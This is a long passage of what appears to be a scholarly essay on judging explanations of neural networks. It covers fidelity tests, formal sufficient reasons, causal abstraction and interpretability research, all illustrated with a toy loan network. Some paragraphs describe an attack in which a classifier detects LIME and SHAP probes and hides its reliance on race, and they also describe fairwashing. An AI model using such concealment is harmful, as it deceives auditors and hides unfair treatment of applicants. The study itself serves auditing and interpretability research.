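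Prob combined with map is a fidelity test with a pass mark, so whether a surrogate passes depends on the mix of applicants. With a threshold of 90 per cent, the loan surrogate passes if 50 of 1,000 applicants are of type (1, 1, 1), which gives a fidelity of 95 per cent, and fails if 400 are, which gives 60 per cent. Sullivan suspects that even 80 per cent may be too low to support a claim about causes. She thinks a probabilistic rule could suit developers looking for bugs or bias, but that users may want the actual reason for a decision, which may not be the most probable one.

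Elimination tests one decision at a time. It requires the network's output to stay the same when any of the supposedly irrelevant features are removed. The loan surrogate treats debt and postcode as irrelevant. At (1, 0, 0), changing either one alone doesn't change the approval, but changing both reverses it. A test that removed one feature at a time would therefore count both as irrelevant. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) describes the general problem that two features may be "individually irrelevant yet jointly critical". Sullivan's formula avoids this problem because Y can be any set of the supposedly irrelevant features, including all of them.

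The formula does not settle what it means to remove a feature. The loan network needs a value for every input, so we can only replace one value with another, and the result depends on which value we choose:

| How we remove debt and postcode | Applicants for whom the income rule passes elimination |
|---|---|
| Switch each value to its opposite | The four low-income types |
| Set each value to 0 | Every type except (1, 1, 1) |
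| Set each value to 1 | The four low-income types and (1, 1, 1) |

Setting values to 0 is the most lenient method here because it never creates an applicant with both high debt and a flagged postcode. Setting them to 1 changes nothing for the applicant at (1, 1, 1), so the surrogate passes there even though it wrongly predicts that the bank will approve this applicant. This supports Sullivan's suggestion that a surrogate may need to satisfy both map and elimination.

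An explanation can pass both rules and still not be helpful. The applicant with a low income, high debt and a flagged postcode found a better-paid job and was refused again. For her first application, the surrogate passes map because it correctly predicts a refusal. It also passes elimination, however we remove the features, because the network refuses everyone with a low income. Elimination checks whether the surrogate's features are enough to produce the decision, but not whether changing them would reverse it.

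### Testing what an explanation leaves out

Sullivan wrote in 2024 that she knew of no experimental test that captures elimination. Deletion tests come fairly close. In these tests, researchers blank out the features that an explanation ranks highest, a few at a time, and see how quickly the network's output changes. But elimination concerns the features that the explanation leaves out. Researchers can instead keep the top-ranked features and blank out the rest. This is closer to what Sullivan wanted, but researchers usually try only one kind of blank and one order of removal. An explanation that omits twenty features has over a million possible sets Y, and each removed feature could take many values.

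Formal methods replace these trials with a proof. They look for a *sufficient reason*, a set of features that guarantees the output. Let S be a set of features of the input x. S is a sufficient reason for the network's decision if

f(x_S ; z_rest) = f(x) for every z in B.

Here x_S means that the features in S keep their actual values, z supplies values for all the others, and B is the range of allowed inputs. The other features can take any combination of values in B, so one proof covers every set Y and every replacement value within that range. A sufficient reason is *minimal* if we can't drop any feature from it without losing the guarantee.

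The approval at (1, 0, 0) has two minimal sufficient reasons, {I = 1, D = 0} and {I = 1, P = 0}, the same two sets that we found with Strevens's method. The surrogate predicts all three approvals correctly but never provides a sufficient reason for them, because high income alone is not sufficient for approval. Low income is sufficient for refusal, so the surrogate does provide a sufficient reason for every refusal of a low-income applicant. For the refused applicant at (1, 1, 1), the only minimal sufficient reason is {D = 1, P = 1}, and the surrogate includes neither condition.

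Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, describe the standard search, which is essentially Strevens's procedure as a computer program. It starts with all the features, tries to drop each in turn, and keeps those whose removal would break the guarantee. The order in which it tries them can change the explanation. At (1, 0, 0), trying to drop debt first leaves the postcode in the explanation, while trying the postcode first leaves debt. Both explanations are true and minimal, so a bank that preferred not to discuss postcodes could choose the second order. A fuller explanation would be that the applicant has a high income and does not have *both* high debt and a flagged postcode, but a list of fixed features can't express that.

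Bassan and colleagues also used proofs to check two faster methods, Anchors and SIS, which look for sufficient sets of features by sampling. They tested networks that classify handwritten digits, traffic signs and small photographs of objects, using 100 images of each kind. The features selected were sufficient for at most 25 per cent of the digits, 17 per cent of the traffic signs and 3 per cent of the photographs. These rates are low, but a set of features fails the proof if even one rare combination of values for the other features changes the classification, and neither method guarantees more than near-sufficiency. This is close to the experiment that Sullivan was looking for, but it did not test LIME, so it does not show how often LIME would fail.

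### What the proofs cost

Anchors took 0.14 seconds on average to explain a traffic sign, while the standard proof-based search took about six and a half hours. Checking whether one set of features is sufficient is an NP-complete problem, so the running time of every known method grows exponentially with the size of the problem in the worst case. Finding a minimal sufficient reason takes roughly one such check per feature, and finding the smallest one can take exponentially many.

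Bassan and colleagues used their own simplified model to reduce the time for a traffic sign to under three hours. They merge neurons that behave alike, which gives a smaller network that outputs a range of values guaranteed to contain the original network's output. If a set of features is sufficient for the smaller network, it is also sufficient for the original. If it isn't, it may still be sufficient for the original, and the program can separate some of the merged neurons and try again.

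People can't read this smaller network, so it doesn't explain anything by itself. But its builders know how it simplifies the target network, and that its errors can make an explanation longer than necessary but never insufficient. Knoks and Raleigh thought we lack this kind of knowledge about ordinary surrogates.

Researchers can still produce formal explanations only for small networks. In 2026 Boumazouza and colleagues worked with a classifier of 32-by-32-pixel photographs that, going by its layout, has a little over 100,000 weights. They believed that nobody had produced formal explanations for a network this complex before. Exact methods ran out of time or memory. Their approximate method needed about 32 minutes per image for its main search, on a powerful graphics processor. On average it proved that between 241 and 476 of the 1,024 pixels were irrelevant, depending on how they set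 it up. The explanation was the remaining pixels, more than half of the image, partly because the method can't always tell that a pixel is irrelevant.

Even that guarantee covers only pixel changes of at most 2/255 of the brightness scale, which is less than one per cent. A pixel could be irrelevant in this sense and still change the decision if someone painted it black.

These limits matter less for a bank whose network has a few dozen inputs. Boumazouza and colleagues report that existing exact methods took about 14 seconds to explain a very small digit classifier with 784 inputs. Although that test also allowed only small changes, formal explanations of modest credit-scoring networks seem feasible. They are far from feasible for the networks behind chatbots, which are many thousands of times larger than the photograph classifier.

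Developers can also choose a network that makes the search easy. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, study networks that process each feature separately and add up the results:

f(x) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

The bank could make its loan decisions in this form, giving two points for a high income, subtracting one for high debt and one for a flagged postcode, and approving anyone with at least one point. The applicant at (1, 0, 0) has two points and would still be approved with one. We can therefore ignore either her debt or her postcode, but not both.

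The algorithm for additive models works in much the same way. It calculates how far each feature could push the total towards the opposite decision, sorts the features by that amount, and frees them from smallest to largest until freeing another could reverse the decision. After the sorting, the number of checks grows only with the logarithm of the number of features. The result is the smallest sufficient reason, which is usually infeasible to compute for other networks. To use this algorithm, developers must give up networks in which one feature changes how another contributes to the score.

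### Inputs that nobody would meet

The formal methods allow only tiny changes, partly to keep the calculation feasible. Larger changes can also make the input unrealistic. If the omitted features can take any value, most of the resulting inputs are nonsense, such as photographs with random pixels or twenty-year-old applicants who have spent thirty years in the same job. The training data contained no such cases, so the network's output for them may be strange. A feature could therefore appear to matter only because removing it produced an input that would never occur in practice.

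Deletion tests have this problem too. If a network stops recognising a dog after we cover the dog's head with a grey rectangle, the cause may be the missing head or the unfamiliar rectangle. The loan example avoids this problem because all eight combinations describe possible people. For most networks, we have to decide which alternatives to consider before we can say whether a factor makes a difference. We can miss important factors if we consider a narrow range, or mistake unimportant factors for important ones if we consider a wide range.

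A dishonest developer can exploit this. In 2020 Dylan Slack and colleagues built classifiers and hid their most important feature from LIME and from SHAP, another method that scores features by their contribution to a decision. They trained a detector to tell real records from the altered copies that these methods create. The classifier used a sensitive feature such as race to make decisions about real people, but switched to a harmless feature whenever the detector recognised an altered copy. LIME learned from the altered copies, so it reported the harmless feature.

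Altered copies of a record can be easy to recognise. Suppose each of a bank's records contains ten pairs of entries that always agree in real life, such as monthly and annual income bands. If an explanation method gives each entry a 50% chance of being switched, only one altered copy in 1,024, on average, will keep all ten pairs consistent.

Sullivan takes the attack as a sign that LIME and SHAP don't reliably satisfy elimination, even when the surrogate matches the network on a large share of inputs. The attack shows that a surrogate with a high score can leave out the main reason for a decision. It doesn't show how often this happens when nobody is trying to deceive, so the tests of Anchors and SIS are better evidence about ordinary networks.

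### High fidelity without the right features

People can also deceive without tampering with the network. In 2019 Ulrich Aïvodji and colleagues described *fairwashing*, which means creating the false impression that a model respects ethical values. They took unfair models trained on real data and found short lists of rules that imitated the models closely but looked much fairer.

Fairwashing is easy in the loan example. If all eight types of applicant are equally common, the network approves half of the people with ordinary postcodes and a quarter of those with flagged ones. The rule "approve when income is high and debt is low" has the same fidelity as the income rule, yet it approves a quarter of each group. An auditor who saw only this rule and its fidelity score would find no sign of unequal treatment. Elimination would reveal the problem, because a flagged postcode turns the approval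 at (1, 1, 0) into a refusal. But the auditor would need access to the network to run that test, and the bank controls that access.

High fidelity can mislead people even when everyone is honest. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained small language models on sequences of brackets to choose the right closing bracket, which must match the most recent bracket still open. The sequences used 20 kinds of bracket, and those in the training data were nested up to 10 deep. The researchers then simplified the internal numbers that determine which earlier brackets influence a prediction, and compared the simplified networks with the originals.

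For sequences whose pattern of opening and closing had appeared in training, they could compress those numbers to as few as four dimensions and still get the same prediction almost every time. For new patterns, the original network was still nearly perfect, but the simplified version often disagreed with it, so anyone relying on the simplified version would have expected the network to do worse than it did.

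A different simplification, which allowed only one earlier bracket to influence each prediction, erred by doing slightly better than the original on sequences nested more deeply than those in training. It matched the original well on other sequences.

Friedman and colleagues found a similar gap in larger networks they trained to predict the next character of Java programs. The simplified versions agreed with the originals more often on Java than on JavaScript, PHP or Go. The gap was larger for some tasks, such as repeating a name from earlier in the program. In the most extreme case, simplifying one component lowered agreement on that task to 75 per cent for Java and 61 per cent for the unfamiliar languages. They found no clear gap for Java programs with deeper nesting, so unfamiliar inputs do not always lower agreement. All these networks were small, and Friedman and colleagues simplified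 only one component at a time.

Their explanation is that the compression keeps whatever varies most across the examples used to fit it. In the bracket networks, this included whether a bracket was at an odd or even depth, which was often sufficient for familiar sequences. The networks also used finer distinctions that varied less but mattered for unfamiliar sequences. So a feature can account for very little of the variation in the data and still affect the output.

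Strevens's criterion therefore has to be applied to a stated set of inputs. The discarded dimensions made almost no difference on familiar sequences but a large difference on new patterns. Friedman and colleagues discovered the limits of their simplified networks only because they had held out several kinds of unfamiliar input and tested the networks on each.

### Trading fidelity against simplicity

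Strevens's criterion requires an explanation to include every factor that makes a difference, however long the explanation becomes. Formal methods follow the same principle. Boumazouza and colleagues treat fidelity as a fixed requirement and use length only to choose among explanations that meet it. But their explanations of photographs contain hundreds of pixels, so people who want a readable explanation may have to accept some error.

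Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, quote a proposal by Søgaard to treat this as a minimisation problem. We choose the surrogate with the lowest weighted sum of its discrepancy from the network and its size. In a simple version,

cost(g) = w × (number of inputs g gets wrong) + (number of features g uses),

where w is the importance we give to errors. LIME's formula has the same structure. For the loan network, the costs are:

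| Surrogate | Features used | Inputs it gets wrong | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse everyone | 0 | 3 | 3w |
| Approve when income is high | 1 | 1 | w + 1 |
| Approve when income is high and debt is low | 2 | 1 | w + 2 |
| Approve when income is high, unless debt is high and the postcode is flagged | 3 | 0 | 3 |

If w is below 0.5, the best surrogate is "refuse everyone". Between 0.5 and 2 it is the income rule, and above 2 it is the complete rule. So we can use the formula to justify a useless, misleading or perfect surrogate, depending on the w we choose.

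The choice also depends on who applies. Suppose we count errors per hundred applicants and give each one a weight of 0.1. Adding the exception to the income rule brings in two more features, which adds 2 to the penalty. If 5 applicants in a hundred are of the type (1, 1, 1), the exception reduces the penalty for errors by only 0.5 and isn't worth adding. If 40 in a hundred are, it reduces that penalty by 4 and is worth adding.

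In a framework published in 2020, David Watson and Luciano Floridi treat accuracy, simplicity and relevance to the user as separate quantities instead of adding them into one score. They look for explanations that nobody could improve in one respect without making them worse in another. On accuracy and simplicity alone, this would rule out the debt rule in the table, because the income rule is shorter and makes no more errors. The other three rules would remain, and someone would still have to choose one, but they could see what they were giving up more easily than with a total score.

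Schuster and Boge say that the right balance between faithfulness and simplicity depends on the context. Researchers who are debugging a network, or using medical AI to learn about the signs of an illness, need a more faithful explanation, while someone deciding whether to trust a single prediction would generally prefer a simpler one. But that person is less likely than a researcher to notice what is missing, so it is not obvious that they should get the less faithful version.

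Whoever builds the surrogate usually sets the weight. In LIME, they do this by choosing how many features to allow, and the people who receive the explanation may never learn that there was a choice. The bank gains from a short explanation that doesn't mention postcodes, while all the errors of the income rule fall on applicants with a high income, high debt and a flagged postcode. In a weighted sum, these errors count the same as any others. The bank could count them more heavily, but then it would have to decide whose questions the explanation should answer, which depends on the explanation's purpose and not on the formula.

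## Matching the network's internal mechanism

Deletion tests and formal proofs show which inputs matter to a network's decisions, but not how the network combines them. Some philosophers and computer scientists think the important question is how it combines them. In their view, a surrogate explains a network only if its parts correspond to what happens inside the network, and a surrogate that reaches the same answers in a different way only imitates it.

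Durán's demand for a formal link is an early version of this view. *Dissecting scientific explanation in AI (sXAI)* separates what does the explaining from what we want to explain, and treats the relation between them as a third component. For a surrogate, that relation has to connect two different systems, the surrogate and the network. As Knoks and Raleigh present his argument, we have no basis for applying a surrogate's explanation to the network unless the two are similar or *isomorphic*, meaning that their parts can be paired one-to-one in a way that preserves the relations among them. Durán complains that nobody spells out what the connection is.

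Knoks and Raleigh agree with him about methods such as LIME, which never look inside the network. But they warn that without further constraints, isomorphisms and similarities will be "too cheap and abundant" to prove anything.

The bank's network approves three of the eight types of applicant. Suppose the bank also has eight parking spaces, three of them under a roof. We can pair the approved types with the covered spaces and the refused types with the uncovered ones, and the pairing will match every decision the network makes. But it explains none of them, because we had to know the decisions to set it up, and moving the roof would not change who gets a loan. For a pairing between a surrogate and the network to be useful, changing a part of the surrogate should have an effect that matches the effect of changing the corresponding part of the network.

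### Two networks that make the same decisions

The bank's network first checks whether an applicant has both high debt and a flagged postcode, and then combines the result with her income. A different network could make the same decisions with three units. The first outputs 1 if I − D exceeds 0.5, which happens when income is high and debt is low. The second outputs 1 if I − P exceeds 0.5, which happens when income is high and the postcode is not flagged. The third approves the loan if the sum of those two outputs exceeds 0.5. We call the bank's network the *joint-check network* and this one the *separate-check network*.

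The two networks agree on all eight inputs, so nobody could tell them apart by their decisions alone. But they differ if an engineer switches off one internal unit by fixing its output at 0. The joint-check network then follows the rule "approve when income is high". The separate-check network follows either "approve when income is high and the postcode is ordinary" or "approve when income is high and debt is low", depending on which unit she switched off. These three rules are the surrogates that tied on fidelity, each with seven correct answers out of eight.

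Looking inside the bank's network therefore gives us a reason to choose the income rule, which is the network with one unit removed. To get either of the other rules, the engineer would have to tamper with the network's inputs, for example by treating every postcode as flagged. Yet only the income rule gives the wrong answer to the applicant at (1, 1, 1), so the surrogate that best fits the mechanism can still be useless to the person asking.

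That applicant has no reason to care which network the bank uses, because both refuse her and both would approve her if she paid off her debt. The engineer does care, because she needs to know what will happen when she alters a unit. Mechanisms also matter when a network has too many possible inputs to test. If we know how the network computes its output, we may be able to predict its response to an input that nobody has tried. This is the best argument for requiring a simplified model of a large network to match its mechanism.

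### Swapping internal states

Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* try to work out the algorithms inside trained networks, and many of them use *causal abstraction* to test their proposals. A simple causal model is a causal abstraction of a network if there is a mapping between them under which interventions on the model and on the network's internals have matching effects. Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern published a general definition in 2019, and Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed ways to apply the idea to neural networks. For the bank's network, the test has four steps:

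1. Choose a simple causal model. Ours has an internal variable F, which is 1 if debt is high and the postcode is flagged, and it approves the loan if I = 1 and F = 0.
2. Map F to a part of the network, in this case the first unit.
3. Run the network on one applicant, record the value of that unit, and insert it while the network is processing a different applicant.
4. Make the same swap in the simple model, and compare the two decisions.

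The table shows what happens when we process an applicant with a high income, low debt and an ordinary postcode, and insert values from two other applicants. We write each applicant as (I, D, P).

| Source of the inserted value | Simple model | Joint-check network | Separate-check network, one unit swapped | Separate-check network, both units swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | approve | approve | approve | **refuse** |
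| (0, 1, 1) | refuse | refuse | **approve** | refuse |

The joint-check network matches the simple model both times. The separate-check network fails to match it in one of the two cases, whichever units we swap, because both of its internal units output 0 for everyone with a low income. For these applicants, the units therefore don't encode the variable F, which is whether an applicant has both high debt and a flagged postcode.

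The usual score is *interchange intervention accuracy*, the share of swaps after which the network and the simple model give the same output. Our eight types of applicant allow 64 swaps, including swaps between applicants of the same type. The joint-check network matches the simple model on all 64. The separate-check network matches it on 44 (69 per cent) if we swap one unit and 40 (62.5 per cent) if we swap both.

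These scores should be compared with a baseline. Most swaps in the simple model leave the decision unchanged, so a unit that influences nothing would still score 52 out of 64, or 81 per cent. Without that baseline, a reader might think that a proposed mechanism scoring 81 per cent was mostly right.

In larger networks, a variable often has no unit of its own. Suppose one unit held I + F and another held I − F. Swapping either unit's value would affect both variables. But half the sum of the two values is I and half the difference is F, so we could convert the values into I and F, swap F alone, and convert back. The conversion is called an *alignment map*. Geiger and colleagues' method, distributed alignment search, trains the map so that the network's outputs after swaps match the simple model's as often as possible. Researchers then score the map on swaps not used in training.

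### Putting a number on what is lost

Exact causal abstraction is a very demanding standard. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) uses a version in which the simple model must also give the same output as the network on every input. This is the same requirement as Sullivan's map rule, and almost no global surrogate meets it.

Beckers, Halpern and Frederick Eberhardt extended the definition to models that match only approximately. We choose a measure of distance between outcomes and use it to compare the result of each intervention on the detailed system with the result of the matching intervention on the simple model. The largest distance is the simple model's maximum error. If we know how likely the different cases are, we can also calculate its average error.

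For loans, we could set the distance to 0 when two decisions match and 1 when they conflict. The income rule's largest distance over the possible inputs is then 1, the worst possible, because it gets one type of applicant wrong. "Refuse everyone" has the same largest distance. The two rules' average distances differ, but the average here is the share of applicants a rule gets wrong, so it adds no information beyond fidelity.

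We could also count some errors as worse than others. An applicant about to sign a contract for a house would probably want a false prediction of approval to count more than a false prediction of refusal. As with the weighted sum of errors and length, someone has to choose the weights before we can calculate a score.

The mechanism is more informative than the number because it shows where the income rule can fail. The rule is our simple causal model with F fixed at 0, so it can be wrong only for people with both high debt and a flagged postcode. The range of inputs and interventions over which people can rely on the rule is its *domain of validity*. The bank could print the exception next to the rule.

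In this case, correspondence gives us the independent understanding of the network that Knoks and Raleigh thought we lacked. Someone who starts from the mechanism and fixes one variable knows what she has left out and when it will matter, as does a physicist who drops the later terms of the virial equation to get the ideal gas law. This is a strong reason to want surrogates that match a network's internals, provided we can tell when they do.

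### Mappings that can fit anything

Sutter and colleagues show that a perfect score on the swapping test can be worthless as evidence. They prove that if there is no limit on how complex the alignment map can be, then under certain assumptions any network that solves a task matches any algorithm for that task.

One assumption is that each layer of the network keeps enough information to tell all inputs apart. Another is that, for every possible output, each layer has some internal state that would produce it. The inputs must also be countable, as texts and digital images are, and the network must have room for the algorithm's variables in the right order. Sutter and colleagues think these conditions are reasonable for language models but acknowledge that some can fail.

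The proof works roughly as follows. If every input leaves its own distinct trace in a layer, a complicated enough map can contain a table that matches each trace to the value the algorithm's variable would have for that input. After a swap, the map can select whatever internal state leads to the output the algorithm requires. The map then does all of the algorithm's computation. We used the answers to build the parking-space pairing in much the same way.

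The bank's network is too small for a flexible map to do this. Its internal unit outputs 0 for both the applicant at (1, 0, 0) and the one at (1, 1, 0), so no map could use that unit to recover whether income is high and debt is low. This makes the loan example unusually favourable to causal abstraction. Large networks keep far more information about their inputs than they need for any one decision, and a flexible map can use all of it.

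Sutter and colleagues tested whether such maps can be found in practice. In one experiment, they gave a small network two pairs of number lists and trained it to output "true" if the lists matched in both pairs or in neither. They then searched the network for an algorithm that compares the lists within each pair before combining the results. With linear maps, the algorithm was much harder to find in the third layer than in the first, which seemed to show where the network made its comparisons. With a non-linear map, every layer matched the algorithm almost perfectly. The same kind of map reached over 80 per cent accuracy on an untrained network with random weights.

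Sutter and colleagues also used language models from the Pythia family, with between 31 million and 410 million parameters. The task was to complete a sentence with the right name. For example, if Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, the right answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has a variable that records the order in which the names appear. Only the two largest models learned the task, but the researchers could match the algorithm to all of them. The match was perfect before training, when the models had random weights. After training, it was worse for the two smallest models.

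A network with random weights has not learned an algorithm for choosing names, so if it passes the test, the test is measuring what the map can do. A high score therefore means little unless we also know how complicated the map was. These results do not show that every mechanism found with causal abstraction is an illusion, since most researchers use much simpler maps.

### More than one mechanism

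More than one mechanism can compute even a very simple mapping. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks so small that they could list and test the candidate explanations. One network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A network could do this by checking that at least one input is true and that they are not both true, or by separately detecting each of the two input combinations that make "exclusive or" true.

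Méloux and colleagues proposed two algorithms and looked for them in every possible group of units. Each algorithm scored perfectly on the swapping test in several places. Restricting the alignment map would not have narrowed down these matches, because the researchers were already swapping whole units without converting their values first.

The same problem arose with the opposite approach. Many researchers first look for a *circuit*, a part of the network that reproduces the behaviour of the whole, and then ask what it computes. In the "exclusive or" network, many different circuits gave the right answer every time, and each had several valid interpretations.

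Philosophers of science often accept that one phenomenon can have several explanations because people ask different questions about it or simplify it in different ways. To exclude these harmless differences, Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible only if both address the same behaviour and simplify it in the same way, but propose different algorithms or locate the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

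Some of the remaining conflicts may be less serious than they look, because a network can contain both mechanisms. Suppose the bank combined its network with the separate-check network and approved a loan whenever either half would approve it. An engineer could switch off either half and find that the other reproduced every decision. Each half would then be a perfect circuit, even though the two work differently, but it would be a mistake to present one of them as the whole mechanism. The swapping test would reveal that mistake here, since changing an internal value in one half often makes no difference while the other half still approves the loan.

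The definition also seems to count differences that are only in labelling. We could read a 1 from the first unit of the bank's network as "high debt and a flagged postcode", or read a 0 as "low debt or an ordinary postcode". These readings correspond to different logic gates (AND and OR), but a loan applicant or an engineer would learn the same thing from either.

But when two different algorithms both pass every possible swap, redundancy and labelling do not account for the difference between them. More swaps can't separate them either, so we need some other reason to choose. One option Méloux and colleagues discuss is to accept any explanation that lets people predict or control the network, rather than demand a unique one. Others are to adopt stricter criteria or to require several kinds of evidence at once. They studied tiny networks, and larger ones may have more or fewer rival explanations.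 Still, passing the usual tests does not show that a surrogate is the only one that would pass them.

### Restricting the map

The obvious response to Sutter and colleagues is to allow only simple maps, such as linear ones. In their experiments on the largest Pythia model, the most flexible map gave a nearly perfect match throughout training, even before the model had learned anything. The accuracy of linear maps rose at about the same time as the model's performance, as we would expect if the maps were detecting a mechanism the model learned in training.

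Sutter and colleagues are tempted to allow only linear maps but say they cannot give a formal argument for doing so. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they too may have been learning part of the task. The restriction also depends on the *linear representation hypothesis*, the idea that networks store each feature along particular directions in their internal space, and there is evidence that networks store some features in other ways. The dilemma in the paper's title is that insisting on linear maps will miss those features, while allowing more flexible maps risks finding mechanisms that aren't there.

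A second response is to require the map to work on new cases. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names, its accuracy was low. A map that captured how the model tracks the order of names should not depend on which names they are. The choice of new cases matters, because the same maps were accurate on unseen sentences that used familiar names. An ordinary test set would not have exposed the problem.

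Researchers had a similar debate about *probes*, small models trained to read a feature off a network's internal states. A powerful probe may learn the feature itself instead of finding it in the network. Researchers proposed safeguards such as measuring how much a probe could memorise, or reporting its accuracy together with its complexity. None settled how complex a probe should be, and Sutter and colleagues expect the same difficulty for alignment maps. They recommend choosing a map's complexity case by case, and using linear maps where there is independent reason to think the relevant features are linear.

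Researchers could choose the type of map before seeing the results, try it on an untrained copy of the network, and test it on inputs that differ in ways the mechanism should ignore. A proposed mechanism that passed these checks would be much more credible, though another mechanism could still do equally well, as Méloux and colleagues found.

### Measuring what remains unexplained

Another approach is to accept that the account of the mechanism is incomplete and measure what it leaves out. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic described *replacement models* for this purpose. A replacement model substitutes a larger set of units for parts of a language model, with the units trained to reproduce the outputs of those parts. Only a few units are active at a time, so that people can more easily work out what each one responds to.

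We can then run the replacement on its own and count how often it chooses the same next word as the original. This gives a fidelity score for a surrogate whose parts stand in for particular parts of the network. To study a single response, the researchers also add *error terms*, the differences between the outputs of the original parts and those of their replacements. With these corrections, the replacement gives exactly the original output for that text.

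In the loan example, the income rule gives 1 (approve) for the applicant at (1, 1, 1) and the network gives 0 (refuse), so the error term is −1. Adding it makes the rule's output match the network's. This match is no evidence for the rule, because we calculated the error term from the network's answer. The size of the correction is informative, and here it is as large as it could be. But we can't tell from the −1 that the missing factors were her debt and postcode. When error terms account for a large part of an answer, we can see that the explanation is incomplete, but someone still has to find out what is missing.

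Error terms also cover only the parts of the model that the researchers replaced. Anthropic's method copies the *attention patterns*, which determine how much each earlier word influences the next step, from the original model. It can trace what happens given those patterns, but it can't explain why the model attended to one word rather than another. To check their accounts, the researchers change features inside the original model and compare the effects with their predictions. This is a version of the requirement that interventions have matching effects in the simplified model and the original.

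Compact proofs, which Jason Gross and colleagues introduced in 2024, measure an explanation by what we can prove with it. Suppose a larger bank has a network with 30 yes-or-no inputs, one for high income and 29 for warning signs. Its first unit outputs 1 if the number of warning signs exceeds 28.5, and its second approves the loan if the income input minus that output exceeds 0.5. We want to know how often the rule "approve when income is high" agrees with the network.

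| What we know about the network | What we have to do | What we can guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about its mechanism | Run it on more than a billion inputs | The rule is right on all but one |
| It refuses everyone with a low income | A line of arithmetic | The rule is right on at least half |
| The first unit responds only to all 29 warning signs together | A few lines of arithmetic | The rule is right on all but one |

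Running the network on every input gives a perfect guarantee, but the proof is enormously long. A partial explanation of the network gives a short proof with a weak guarantee, and a better explanation strengthens the guarantee while keeping the proof short. Testing a million random inputs can't replace a proof, because it would miss a one-in-a-billion exception about 999 times in a thousand.

Gross and colleagues applied this idea to small networks that pick the largest number from a list. They found that shorter proofs required more understanding of the mechanism, and that a more faithful account gave tighter guarantees. One advantage over the swapping test is that a wrong account cannot produce a false guarantee, because its proof will either fail or establish very little. Researchers also don't need to show that the mechanism is unique, because two different accounts could each support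 a sound proof.

The compact-proof method becomes difficult when nobody has identified any structure in part of a network. The proof then has to rely on worst-case assumptions about that part, and across many parts these assumptions can add up until the guarantee is useless. Large language models have many such parts. For now, compact proofs are more useful as a standard for what a good explanation should achieve than as a way of checking the surrogates people use.

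### What looking inside can offer

Finding a mechanism takes far more work than running LIME. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, argue that it is worthwhile where safety is at stake. They want researchers to study networks as biologists study organisms, by identifying the parts, finding out what each does, and testing the findings experimentally. Methods like LIME can help explain particular decisions, but in their view we can't learn from any collection of such explanations how the whole network works or how it will behave in a new setting.

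One of Kästner and Crook's examples is CLIP, a network that matches images with text. Sticking a label with the word "phone" on an apple could make CLIP classify the apple as a phone. They say that ordinary reliability tests could not have predicted this. A heatmap might have shown that the label mattered, but not why. Researchers who looked inside CLIP found units that respond both to pictures and to written words. This explained the mistake and let them predict how CLIP would respond to other labels.

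This is good evidence that studying mechanisms can reveal what output tests miss, but weaker evidence for the *holistic* explanations that Kästner and Crook want, which would cover a network's entire functional structure. The researchers could predict CLIP's mistakes from a discovery about one kind of unit, while most of the network remained unexplained. A surrogate may therefore need to match only the part of the mechanism relevant to the question someone is asking.

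Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, make the demand for correspondence explicit by distinguishing *behavioural faithfulness*, where an explanation and a network produce the same outputs, from *explanatory faithfulness*, where their steps match too. An explanation is explanatorily faithful, over a given range of data, to the extent that its intermediate values for each layer are close to the network's own. The separate-check rule would be a perfectly behaviourally faithful account of the bank's network, but not an explanatorily faithful one. The income rule has no intermediate values to compare with the network's.

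They connect understanding with compression. If we understand a pendulum, we can reconstruct its movements from an equation and a starting position, without a long list of measurements. They add that compression is not enough, because people must also be able to use the shorter version. A zip file is shorter than the original, but looking at it doesn't help anyone understand the contents.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also hold that a network has an ideal explanation in terms of the structures it has learned, which they call its *ur-explanation*, and argue that it is unique. Méloux and colleagues' results do not refute this, because there could be one correct account that existing tests fail to identify. But someone choosing between two surrogates needs a test that can identify the correct account, and knowing only that one exists would help little.

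Knoks and Raleigh cited none of this research in their 2022 survey. *Clarifying the Opacity of Neural Networks* (Raleigh and Knoks, 2025), their later paper in *Minds and Machines*, cites many studies of mechanisms inside language models, including work from Anthropic, as well as philosophical work on what it takes for an internal state to represent something.

This approach depends on networks having mechanisms that people can understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's Principle of Explanatory Optimism is the conjecture that humans can understand the algorithms in networks that generalise well, and they argue that mechanistic interpretability cannot succeed without it. They accept that some networks may rely on memorised answers or a jumble of unreliable shortcuts. A faithful account of such a network might be nearly as long as the network, and insisting on correspondence would then mean rejecting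 every surrogate short enough to read.

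## Agreement between methods and exposure to testing

Few people who rely on a surrogate know the mechanism of the network it models, and for the largest networks nobody does. Users can still check the surrogate by comparing it with explanations from other methods. They can also use it to predict what the network will do with a new input, then run the network and compare the result with the prediction.

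### Independent errors

In 1966, the ecologist Richard Levins gave the best-known argument for comparing models, which Schuster and Boge quote in the version "truth is the intersection of independent lies". Every model of an ecosystem contains falsehoods, but if several models with different falsehoods lead to the same result, the result probably doesn't depend on any one of those falsehoods.

This argument is strongest in cases like the loan example, where three rules tied on fidelity. Each rule is wrong about one of the eight types of applicant, and no two rules are wrong about the same type. All three rules are right about the five types on which they agree. On each of the other three types, two of the rules are right, so a majority vote matches the network on all eight.

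The argument fails when the models make the same errors. Suppose three methods each look for the best single-feature rule. All three will return "approve when income is high" and be wrong about the applicant at (1, 1, 1).

Suppose two methods each give the wrong answer one time in five to a yes-or-no question, such as whether the postcode mattered. If their errors are independent, an answer they agree on is right about 94 per cent of the time. If they always make the same errors, it is right 80 per cent of the time, no better than either method alone. LIME and SHAP both work from altered copies of the input, which is why Slack and colleagues could use one trick to make both give misleading explanations.

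### Two kinds of robustness

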